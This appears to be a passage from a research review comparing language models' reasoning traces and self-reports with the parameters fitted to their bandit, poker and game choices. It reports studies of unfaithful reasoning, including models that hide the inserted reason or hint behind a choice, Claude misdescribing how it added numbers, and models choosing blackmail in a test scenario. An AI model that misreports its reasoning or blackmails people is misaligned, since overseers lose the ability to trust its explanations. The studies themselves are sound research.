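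The result for step 17 is weaker evidence against the trace determining the choice than it seems. Each of the 20 replies included the rest of the thought. If every one of them stated that button 2 had the better average and then chose it, the count would never change, even if the choice depended entirely on that statement. A forced answer avoids this problem. Unlike the prompt Zhang and colleagues used, this one also contained the model's earlier thoughts, so the written reasoning from the previous 16 rounds could have determined the choice.

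Rahn and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's activations that correlated with uncertain choices. Adding this pattern while the model was writing made its choices more random and its thoughts mention variance and uncertainty more often. A single internal change can therefore affect both the words and the choice. Researchers could test whether the change in words caused the change in choices by giving the new thoughts to the unaltered model and forcing an answer.

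Later studies forced the model to answer partway through far more traces. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model stated a final decision in the trace, its preference had nearly always settled before that statement, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

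*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models answering maths, logic and science questions. Usually a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence. That sentence often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. The study excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so answers in general probably settle even earlier. In a bandit task, a reason near the end of a trace may therefore come too late to affect the choice, so coders should record where each reason appears.

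Cutting a reasoning trace short can also change a choice for reasons unrelated to the trace's content. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B decide when to speak in a group conversation. Without reasoning, it spoke almost every time. Cutting its traces short changed many decisions, but replacing them with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, because disrupting the format pushed the model towards its behaviour without reasoning. Compared with filler, the first half of the real trace brought decisions modestly closer to those made with the full trace.

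A bandit test needs the same control, since a model can have very different fitted parameters with and without reasoning. It also needs choices between machines that look about equally good. Mendi and Bent found that the probability of the decision was near one whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, and the same could happen in a bandit whenever one machine is far ahead.

### Changing a stated value or conclusion

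The protocol in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a calculation, works out the answer that should follow, and checks whether the model gives that answer. It also includes a placebo edit that leaves the meaning unchanged.

In a bandit, a trace might give machine 1 an average of 12 and machine 2 an average of 7. Researchers could change the 12 to 2, stop the trace before its conclusion and see which machine the model chooses. The placebo could be "twelve" instead of 12. Repeating this with many different values would allow them to fit two versions of β at once:

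P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_w × written gap + β_h × true gap)))

The written gap is the difference between the averages in the edited trace, and the true gap is the difference between the averages of the rewards listed in the prompt. In this example, the written gap is −5 and the true gap is 5. If β_w is 0.4 and β_h is 0, the probability of choosing machine 1 is 0.12, and β describes the written reasoning. If β_w is 0 and β_h is 0.4, the probability is 0.88, and β describes a process beneath the written reasoning. If both are 0.2, the probability is 0.5. In unedited traces with correct averages, the two gaps are equal, so an ordinary fit would return a β of 0.4 in all three cases.

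How much a model relies on what it has written depends on how difficult the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in traces that had led to correct answers, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When they altered the arithmetic, Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, most of which it can solve, but in 64.5% of cases on harder multistep arithmetic. Comparing two averages is easy after ten rounds, so a model might ignore an altered average then but rely on it after 100 rounds. The same parameter could then describe the model's written reasoning in the long game and computation it doesn't write down in the short one.

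A model that keeps its choice may still have used the trace. For example, it may write "wait, the average is 12" and then choose machine 1. That correction is part of the written reasoning and may have produced the choice. Only cases where the model keeps its choice without correcting the text are evidence that something other than the written reasoning determined it. Such cases are hard to count. Among the cases where Jia and Mu's models still answered correctly, a language model judge labelled from 4% to 89% as silent bypass, depending on its instructions.

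Okcu and colleagues also tested the effect of inserting a conclusion. They added a sentence asserting that the second most likely move was correct, then forced the model to answer. The model always switched to that move if the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases if it had been 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. These figures probably overstate the influence of ordinary reasoning, because the model had no chance to reconsider and could repeat the last move named.

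In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought about avoiding an obvious candidate, such as Einstein, into the reasoning trace and let the model continue. Without the inserted thought, the candidate appeared in over 99% of lists. With it, the rate fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason given for avoiding the candidate.

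When Hao and colleagues then asked why the candidate was missing, the models usually gave another explanation. They mentioned the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of answers when it expressed hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it sounded plausible. A trace can therefore determine a choice even if the model later explains that choice differently. But the inserted thoughts were more like orders than reasons, so an altered average in a bandit task might have less effect.

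### Grafting a trace from another history

Researchers can also leave the trace unedited and change the history that precedes it. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the trace from another, in which the model had made a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the move from the trace's original decision had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the trace. The move from the prompt's original decision had a probability of only 0.13 to 0.17, although the prompt showed the whole grid.

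After grafting reasoning traces from a bandit task into prompts with different histories, researchers could fit the parameters twice, once using the histories the traces came from and once using the histories in the prompts. φ and β would describe the written reasoning if their usual values appeared only in the first fit, or a process underlying that reasoning if they appeared only in the second.

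A grafted trace will often contradict the list of past rewards, and the model might then ignore the trace. Matched histories avoid this and can test one parameter at a time. Suppose two histories contain the same rewards for each planet but end on different planets. A trace that only compares averages is consistent with both. If the model still favours the planet it visited last when given the same trace after both histories, ρ reflects something outside the written reasoning. If this preference disappears, it probably depends on what the model normally writes after each history.

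Even when the choice follows the trace, the trace may not mention what caused the choice. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected traces that led to this answer without mentioning the hint, and put increasingly long portions of these traces into prompts that didn't contain the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, usually with a gradual increase. The hint had evidently influenced the answer through many small effects on the reasoning.

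A tendency to repeat choices could work the same way, for instance by making a model search more thoroughly for good results on the planet it visited last. In that case, ρ would depend on the written text, even though the text would not mention repetition.

### Resampling traces from the same history

Edits and grafts can use text that the model would never have written. Macar and colleagues compared such text with the model's own in a scenario where models can blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail and sentences taken from other traces both had little effect. Sentences that the model generated at the same point in the trace had much larger effects. So when a crude edit doesn't change a choice, that is only weak evidence that the trace doesn't matter.

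In a bandit task, researchers could generate 100 replies to the same history. Suppose 40 of them mention how little the model knows about Planet Y. If 30 of those 40 choose Y (75%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%), the reason and the choice are correlated. But a model that was already inclined to choose Y might also be more likely to write the reason.

To test whether the stated reason influences the choice, researchers would go back to the point just before the reason appears, generate alternative sentences that don't mention it, and let the model finish. If the share choosing Y fell to about 20%, the reason would have influenced the choice, and a positive φ would describe the written reasoning. If the share stayed near 75%, φ would describe something underlying the written reasoning.

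A deleted reason often reappears later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it was gone. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which also used resampling, found that sentences which plan or express uncertainty had more influence than those which calculate or recall facts. "I should check Y again" might therefore affect a bandit choice more than the averages listed before it.

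Resampling can also show when the randomness that β measures arises. If replies to the same history reach different conclusions and each choice follows its conclusion, the randomness arises while the model is writing its reasoning. If the conclusions are all the same but the choices differ, it arises after the reasoning.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action in poker

Evidence from poker suggests that models almost always act on the conclusion they reach. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play 200 hands each of Texas Hold'em. When the prompt asked for the decision on a labelled line before the action, the action differed from the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek.

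When a program instead searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the measured mismatch was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often picked up options that the model had mentioned and then rejected. A bandit prompt should therefore ask for a line that names the chosen machine.

Wang ran further games with Haiku and DeepSeek to study the step from reasoning to conclusion. The prompt told the model to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it, so paying 10 into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. The rule, which the prompt supplied, was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

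Wang compared each decision with the one the rule gave for a simulated chance of winning. Haiku's decisions matched this reference 62% of the time. The table sorts the errors by cause.

| | Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with a badly estimated chance of winning | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Errors where the decision contradicted the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Errors in borderline cases | 28.8% | 40.1% |
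| Contradictions as a share of all decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

So the conclusion usually followed from the reasoning, and the gap is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The last row may be slightly too low because it omits contradictions that happened to agree with the reference.

Of Haiku's contradictions, 99.5% were too cautious, so they were far from random. In one reply, it estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated the rule, which required a raise, and decided to call. Only then did it write that the hand was of "marginal strength", so those words can't have produced the decision. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

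Fitting a raising threshold to Haiku's choices would probably give a value well above 0.05. That value would describe the choices better than the rule Haiku had just written down, and the difference would reflect caution that isn't in the rule.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) had already reported a "knowing-doing gap" in poker. In Wang's results, most of this gap appears before the reasoning reaches its conclusion. Gemma 2's error in its printed reply under the UCB rule also came before the conclusion. But Wang did not edit any traces, so the close match between labelled decisions and actions does not prove that the label determines the action. Changing the label from "call" to "raise" and letting the model finish would test this.

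### Beliefs about an opponent

A model's choice may depend on a belief it forms while writing, such as what kind of opponent it is facing. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each game, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 30 rounds against one of five simple opponents. After every sentence of the model's trace, the researchers asked which of the five opponents it was facing and, separately, whether it would cooperate or defect.

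The table shows where in the trace the belief typically stopped changing, and the average probability of the best move before and after reasoning.

| Opponent | Belief settles | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Random | 67% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 82% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

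The belief usually settled before the choice, which became final only after about 98% of the trace. This is much later than in the grid task, partly because Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a stricter criterion. They required the probabilities to stop changing, whereas Okcu and colleagues required only that the preferred move stay the same.

Reasoning made play worse against tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief about this opponent, it had held the right one earlier in the trace. The model expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not its belief was correct, and it rarely recovered from a wrong belief.

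Tirapongprasert and colleagues call this premature commitment. The term fits in that the model became more certain than the history justified, although its belief about tit-for-tat typically settled late in each trace. Some mistakes were unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects.

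The same failure appeared in the activations. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that lists the words a model is poised to produce at each point. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in the lists 605 tokens before the trace mentioned exploitation. The model then abandoned its correct belief and defected. In 74% of rounds across all games, the lists included words about exploitation but the trace never did.

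A fitted tendency to defect could therefore reflect a concern that the model seldom writes down. The evidence is only suggestive, because Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not remove the concern from the activations to see whether the choice changed. They also counted the top 20 words at every token, so a related word could easily appear somewhere in a long trace.

### How faithful traces are now

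Researchers can rarely compare a model's account with its actual mechanism, but Anthropic did so for simple addition in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Claude added two numbers along two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit. For 36 + 59, the first would give something in the nineties and the second a 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. That method gives the same answer, so checking the answer against the explanation could not have revealed the mismatch.

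Doubts about traces go back to older models. Jia and Mu describe two studies from 2023, one in which Turpin and colleagues showed that models justify biased answers without mentioning the bias, and one in which Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that cut traces short or remove steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes more recent findings that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do well, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

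In the conversations Mendi and Bent studied, the model's activations before reasoning predicted its decision to speak hardly better than the conversation alone did (0.66 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Activations after reasoning scored 0.98, so the decision seems to have formed while the model was writing its reasoning.

By contrast, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to predict with high confidence whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written a word. Altering the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace then often justified the new decision. A φ or β fitted to choices like these would mostly describe processing in the activations rather than the reasoning written in the trace.

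A model can answer correctly even when its trace makes no sense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on maths problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. They still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, without ever writing a valid trace. The training was artificial, and the experiment did not test whether the traces influenced the answers.

Recent models can do more without visible reasoning than earlier ones. A bandit task that once required a model to write out averages may no longer require this step. Researchers therefore need to run these tests on the same model whose choices they fit, and at the same level of difficulty.

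## Weighing agreement and conflict as evidence about the algorithm

A trace can influence a choice and still be too vague to show which rule the model followed. If a model writes that it should keep exploring and its fitted φ is positive, the two agree. But that statement is evidence of directed exploration only if models without directed exploration would write it less often.

### The likelihood ratio of a report

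Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report if the hypothesis is true) / P(report if it is false)

The odds of the hypothesis after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis.

Exploration came up in 92% of the traces Akke and colleagues studied. Suppose that this is the rate for models with a positive φ and that the rate for all other models is 90%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.92/0.90, or 1.02. A researcher who thought a positive φ was 50% likely should raise that to 50.5% after reading a trace that mentions exploration. Even if models with a positive φ always mentioned exploration, the ratio would be only 1/0.90, or 1.11, because the other models mention it so often.

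Collecting more traces hardly helps. A trace that doesn't mention exploration has a ratio of 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, so one missing mention cancels about ten mentions. If 46 of 50 traces mention exploration, the combined ratio is only 1.13, even if the traces are treated as independent, which traces from one run are not. Researchers would need about 3,200 independent traces from each kind of model to reliably detect the difference between 92% and 90%.

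A specific report can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the better planet changes once in 100 trials, on trial 41, and the hypothesis is that the model infers such changes instead of just lowering the value of a planet that loses. The model writes "the odds flipped on trial 41". If models that infer changes name a trial within two of the correct one 60% of the time, and other models do so only by luck, 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 12, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 92%.

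That ratio depends on how easily a model could name the right trial without having inferred the change while playing. By the end of the run, the list of results includes 60 trials from after the change, so a model that never noticed the change during play could still find it in the list. If such models succeeded half the time, the ratio would fall to 1.2. Frequent changes also make a random guess more likely to be right. In the planet game with reversals, no set of odds lasts more than 16 trials, so a random guess would fall within two trials of some change at least about 31% of the time, and the ratio could not exceed about 3.

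Ericsson and Simon made a similar argument about people solving problems. Someone who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may just be agreeing. Naming X when asked whether they used any subgoals is better evidence, and mentioning X unprompted is better still. In a bandit task, "Did you try the machine you knew less about?" is the weakest kind of question, because a model can answer yes without the answer depending on how it played.

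How much agreement tells us about the algorithm depends as much on the task as on the question. In one version of matching pennies in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a player would choose Top about half the time whether it followed the equilibrium strategy or just its own prizes. A model's claim to be playing the equilibrium would therefore fit its choices either way. In another version, the prize for matching on Top is four times as large. The equilibrium strategy is still to choose Top half the time, but a player who follows its own prizes would nearly always choose it. All six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies in this version when they reasoned first, so their choices could show that a claim to be playing the equilibrium was false, which the first version could not do.

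Researchers can estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio from models whose rule they know, such as models trained on simulated learners. A fitted parameter also has a likelihood ratio. To estimate it for a positive φ, researchers can simulate players that seek out uncertain arms and players that do not, fit the formula to both groups, and count how often φ is positive in each.

### Agreement from a shared source

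Suppose a positive φ and a judge's label of "exploratory" for the trace each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two are independent given the hypothesis, the combined ratio is 16, which raises a probability of 50% to 94%. But if the judge based the label on the choices, the label adds no evidence, so the ratio is still 4 and the probability rises only to 80%.

Textbook knowledge can also produce both the reported strategy and the fitted parameters. A prompt that resembles a bandit problem may lead a model to write about balancing exploration and exploitation and to try every arm once, because textbooks recommend both. In a short game, trying every arm once could be enough to make φ positive. The model would then seem to have described its strategy correctly, although it never compared how much it knew about each arm. Shuffling the reports among runs with the same prompt would test for this.

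Singh and colleagues found that in some apparent successes at introspection, the models' answers and the internal states they described had a shared source in the input text. In one experiment they re-examined, models read short descriptions of actions and learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters had computed from the models' own activations. The models' success looked like knowledge of an internal state, but simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the model had processed it, predicted one set of labels at least as well. When the researchers broke the connection between another set of labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

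Another experiment tested whether models could predict how strongly they held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. Researchers could apply the same control to a model's self-report in a bandit task by training a classifier to predict the report from the list of choices and rewards. If the classifier's predictions were almost perfect, the report would contain little information beyond what was in the list.

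Singh and colleagues also changed a test in which models had to detect whether researchers had altered their activations. In the original test, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials, so a correct answer did not show which of the two a model had detected. The new version added trials where only the prompt was strange, for instance because it told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported altered activations on these trials too. They still failed to tell the two cases apart when they could choose "the prompt" as an answer.

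### Conflict without a false report

A conflict between words and parameters counts against the words only if the fit, the translation and the data are all sound.

The fit may be misspecified, as when Zhang and colleagues got a positive ρ for UCB. People may also resemble Godara's simulated learner, whose falling learning rate looked like a bias towards gains. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, participants playing the Iowa Gambling Task showed such a bias when the fit kept learning rates constant, but not when the rates could change over time. It was not possible to tell from the choices which formula was right, since the simpler one did better for 55 participants and the other for 54.

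Researchers may also translate a statement into the wrong prediction. For example, they might predict a low α from "One loss isn't enough to make me leave," although a player who stays after one loss and leaves after two can have a fitted α between 0.5 and 0.75 in the earlier reversal example. Researchers would catch this mistake by running the stated rule as a program and fitting the formula to its choices.

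Self-reports and choices may also reflect different periods or settings. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five decision tasks and several mental health questionnaires. The parameters correlated only weakly with the questionnaires, at around 0.1. One possible reason is that the questionnaires covered weeks or a lifetime, while each task lasted half an hour at most. A language model's answer to "How do you usually make decisions?" may be just as weakly related to its choices in one bandit run.

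Noise weakens the connection further. When Pike and colleagues retested 115 of the participants two weeks later, the average reliability of the parameters was 0.43 by a simple estimate, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Statistical theory gives the highest correlation that researchers can expect to observe, even if the underlying quantities match perfectly:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the parameter × reliability of the report)

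If reports had a reliability of 0.8, the limit on the correlation would be 0.58. Fitting both sessions together raised the average reliability of the parameters to 0.64, which would raise the limit to 0.71. Researchers should measure both reliabilities in a language model, by repeating the runs and the questions, before they treat a correlation of 0.5 as a conflict.

### Reports as evidence about the process

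Many people who study verbal reports see them as evidence about how someone reached a decision. The best argument for this is that several processes can produce the same choices, and a verbal report can help show which one was used.

Recent studies support using people's verbal reports as evidence of how they decide. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), a language model identified the reasons people gave for choosing between lotteries, and those reasons fitted their choices in 95% of trials. They also explained the decisions more simply and informatively than reasons inferred from the choices alone. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* used 44,038 pairs of transcripts and risky choices, and found that language models given the transcripts predicted behaviour better than classic cognitive models did. Figures like these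 need careful reading because a transcript may state the choice itself, as in "so I'll take the sure thing".

*Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* comes closer to comparing words with fitted models. People thought aloud while choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Language models rated whether people were evaluating each option as a whole or comparing the options feature by feature. The ratings agreed with formal model comparison. In a second experiment, they also matched changes in strategy that the researchers had asked for. This is stronger evidence because the instructions provide an independent standard.

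The strongest evidence is the experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which Llama wrote programs to explain people's choices between gambles, because it tested whether transcripts improve predictions of other choices. Llama saw nine of each person's choices, with or without the transcript, and repeatedly tried to improve on the best program so far. Xie and colleagues ran this search ten times per person in each condition and kept the program with the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion:

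BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the probability that the program assigns to those choices. A lower score means better predictions after a penalty for complexity.

Transcripts lowered the average score on the ten held-out choices (t(71) = −3.41, p = 0.001), an improvement of about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two conditions. The number of participants whose score improved is weaker evidence, because coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 43 to 29 about one time in eight.

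The held-out choices also guided the search and determined which program won, so the scores are probably too good in both conditions. This doesn't obviously favour the transcripts, but it could if they made Llama propose a wider variety of programs, because one program would then be more likely to fit ten choices by luck. A final set of choices not used in the search would rule this out.

The programs fell into three main families, and adding the transcript often changed which family won:

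- **Integrated utility** programs transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option before comparing the options.
- **Explicit comparator** programs calculate a value for each option and compare the values directly, for instance by subtraction.
- **Rule-based** programs apply conditions before combining the information.

Without the transcript, the best program for some participants was an explicit comparator. For 57% of them, adding the transcript changed the best program to an integrated utility program. Xie and colleagues take such changes as evidence of different mechanisms. But programs from these two families can make identical predictions, since a softmax choice between two values depends only on their difference. Xie and colleagues also don't report how often the family changes when the search is repeated with the same information.

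The result might not carry over to language models. Nine choices between two options contain at most nine bits of information, so a few relevant sentences can add a lot. A bandit run of 300 choices leaves less for the words to add, although they could still help separate φ from ρ. People also differ, and a transcript may reveal what kind of person is choosing. Runs of one language model share the same weights, so there may be fewer such differences between them.

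Thinking aloud may also affect people and models differently. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. The parameters fitted to a language model's choices are often quite different when it writes a reasoning trace, so the trace may be poor evidence about how the same model chooses with reasoning off.

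Llama and the model it was studying could also have learned from the same textbooks. If the traces used the vocabulary of UCB, Llama might write a UCB program even if the model didn't follow that rule. Researchers could repeat the experiment on bandit runs with four versions of the search: choices alone, choices with traces from the same run, choices with traces from other runs, and a second search with choices alone. The traces would be evidence about the process if traces from the same run improved predictions of new choices and traces from other runs did not. So far, the closest result for language models is that some fine-tuned models could report, with moderate accuracy, preferences that researchers had trained into them.

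### Reports as behaviour to be explained

Another view is that a report is more behaviour, so a theory of the model has to explain both why it writes those words and why it chooses those arms. Ericsson and Simon held this view, although they defended the use of verbal reports. They treated words as data, like response times and eye movements, and did not assume that a description of a process was accurate. They compared using verbal reports to weighing an object, which requires at least a simple theory of how the balance works.

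There is a long tradition of using introspection to suggest ideas but not to confirm them. The psychologist Karl Lashley argued in 1923 that introspection could provide a "preliminary survey" but that objective measurement had to follow. Researchers who use traces only to decide which formulas to fit still work this way.

The best argument for treating reports as behaviour is that calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing something about how the reports arise. The estimate that 90% of models without a positive φ would mention exploration is a simple theory of how models report. A better theory would also account for the wording of the prompt, the visible history and the model's training. For example, if removing the word "explore" from the prompt cut mentions of exploration from 92% to 30% without changing φ, the prompt would explain most of those mentions.

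A language model's report of its strategy can be evidence about the process behind its choices, even though the report itself needs explaining. A thermometer reading is useful because people understand what causes it, but researchers know much less about what causes a model's reports. Until they have measured how reports vary with the rule a model follows, it seems safer to treat a report as a hypothesis to test on new choices.

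### Parameters as summaries of choices

The last view is that fitted parameters should not be the standard either, because they only summarise choices under a particular formula. Zhang and colleagues interpret their own parameters this way. The best evidence for this view comes from studies that measured the same people more than once.

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate for good results was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. A participant who said "I learn slowly from rewards" would have seemed right in the first task and wrong in the third.

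Differences between the tasks explain some of this. In the task with the highest rate, one of two boxes held coins and the other was always empty, until they switched. Finding a single coin was enough to identify the right box, so a large change in value made sense. In the task with the lowest rate, the formula also included working memory, which probably accounted for much of the fast learning. So "learning rate" meant different things in different tasks. Age trends also differed between tasks, sometimes in direction.

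Pike and colleagues found that good parameter recovery does not solve this problem. Recovery was excellent for most parameters, yet parameters that should have measured similar things in different tasks were mostly unrelated. Their evidence on learning rates is limited because only two of the five tasks had any, and one of those gave unreliable results.

The evidence on random choice is less negative. Eckstein and colleagues found that noise in people's decisions carried over somewhat between tasks, though less than their methods could have detected. Pike and colleagues found that the strongest correlation between two parameters similar to inverse temperature was 0.23, or 0.35 when they fitted the tasks together. So β may reflect a little of how a player behaves in general, while α seems to depend heavily on the task.

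A model's words and its fitted parameters are not necessarily equally reliable. The parameters at least make definite predictions, which researchers can check against choices left out of the fit. A stated rule can be tested the same way if it runs as a program. Researchers can therefore use new choices to judge both, especially after changing the task so that the stated rule and the fitted formula predict different behaviour. If the formula predicts the new choices better, the words are probably incomplete or wrong. If the stated rule predicts them better, the model has described something that the formula missed.

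### Conclusions and next checks

The table assumes that the words and choices come from the same model, prompt and reasoning setting. A report is specific if it names a rule, frequency or event that few other models would name by chance. "Yes" in the third column means that changing the relevant part of the trace changed the choice in an intervention test. "No" also covers untested cases and self-reports given after the run.

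| Words and parameters | Report | Influence on choice shown? | What to conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Specific | Yes | The stated rule is probably a good description of how the model chose in these runs | Test it on new histories where rival rules favour different arms |
| Agree | Specific | No | The report contains real information, but the model may have inferred it from its past choices | Ask another model to describe the player from the same list |
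| Agree | Generic | Yes | The written reasoning matters, but the report doesn't identify the rule | Resample individual sentences to find which ones change the choice |
| Agree | Generic | No | The agreement is almost no evidence about the process | Count how often models with different parameters write the same thing |
| Conflict | Specific | Yes | The formula or the translation is a likely cause | Run the stated rule as a program and fit the same formula to its choices |
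| Conflict | Specific | No | Either the report or the fit could be wrong | Refit the stated rule, then compare both accounts on new choices |
| Conflict | Generic | Yes | The trace affects the choice, but the general statement may leave out the rule that matters | Compare the model's final written conclusion with its choice, then edit the reasons before it |
| Conflict | Generic | No | The conflict says little, because the report predicted little | Ask for a definite rule or frequency in a copy of the conversation |
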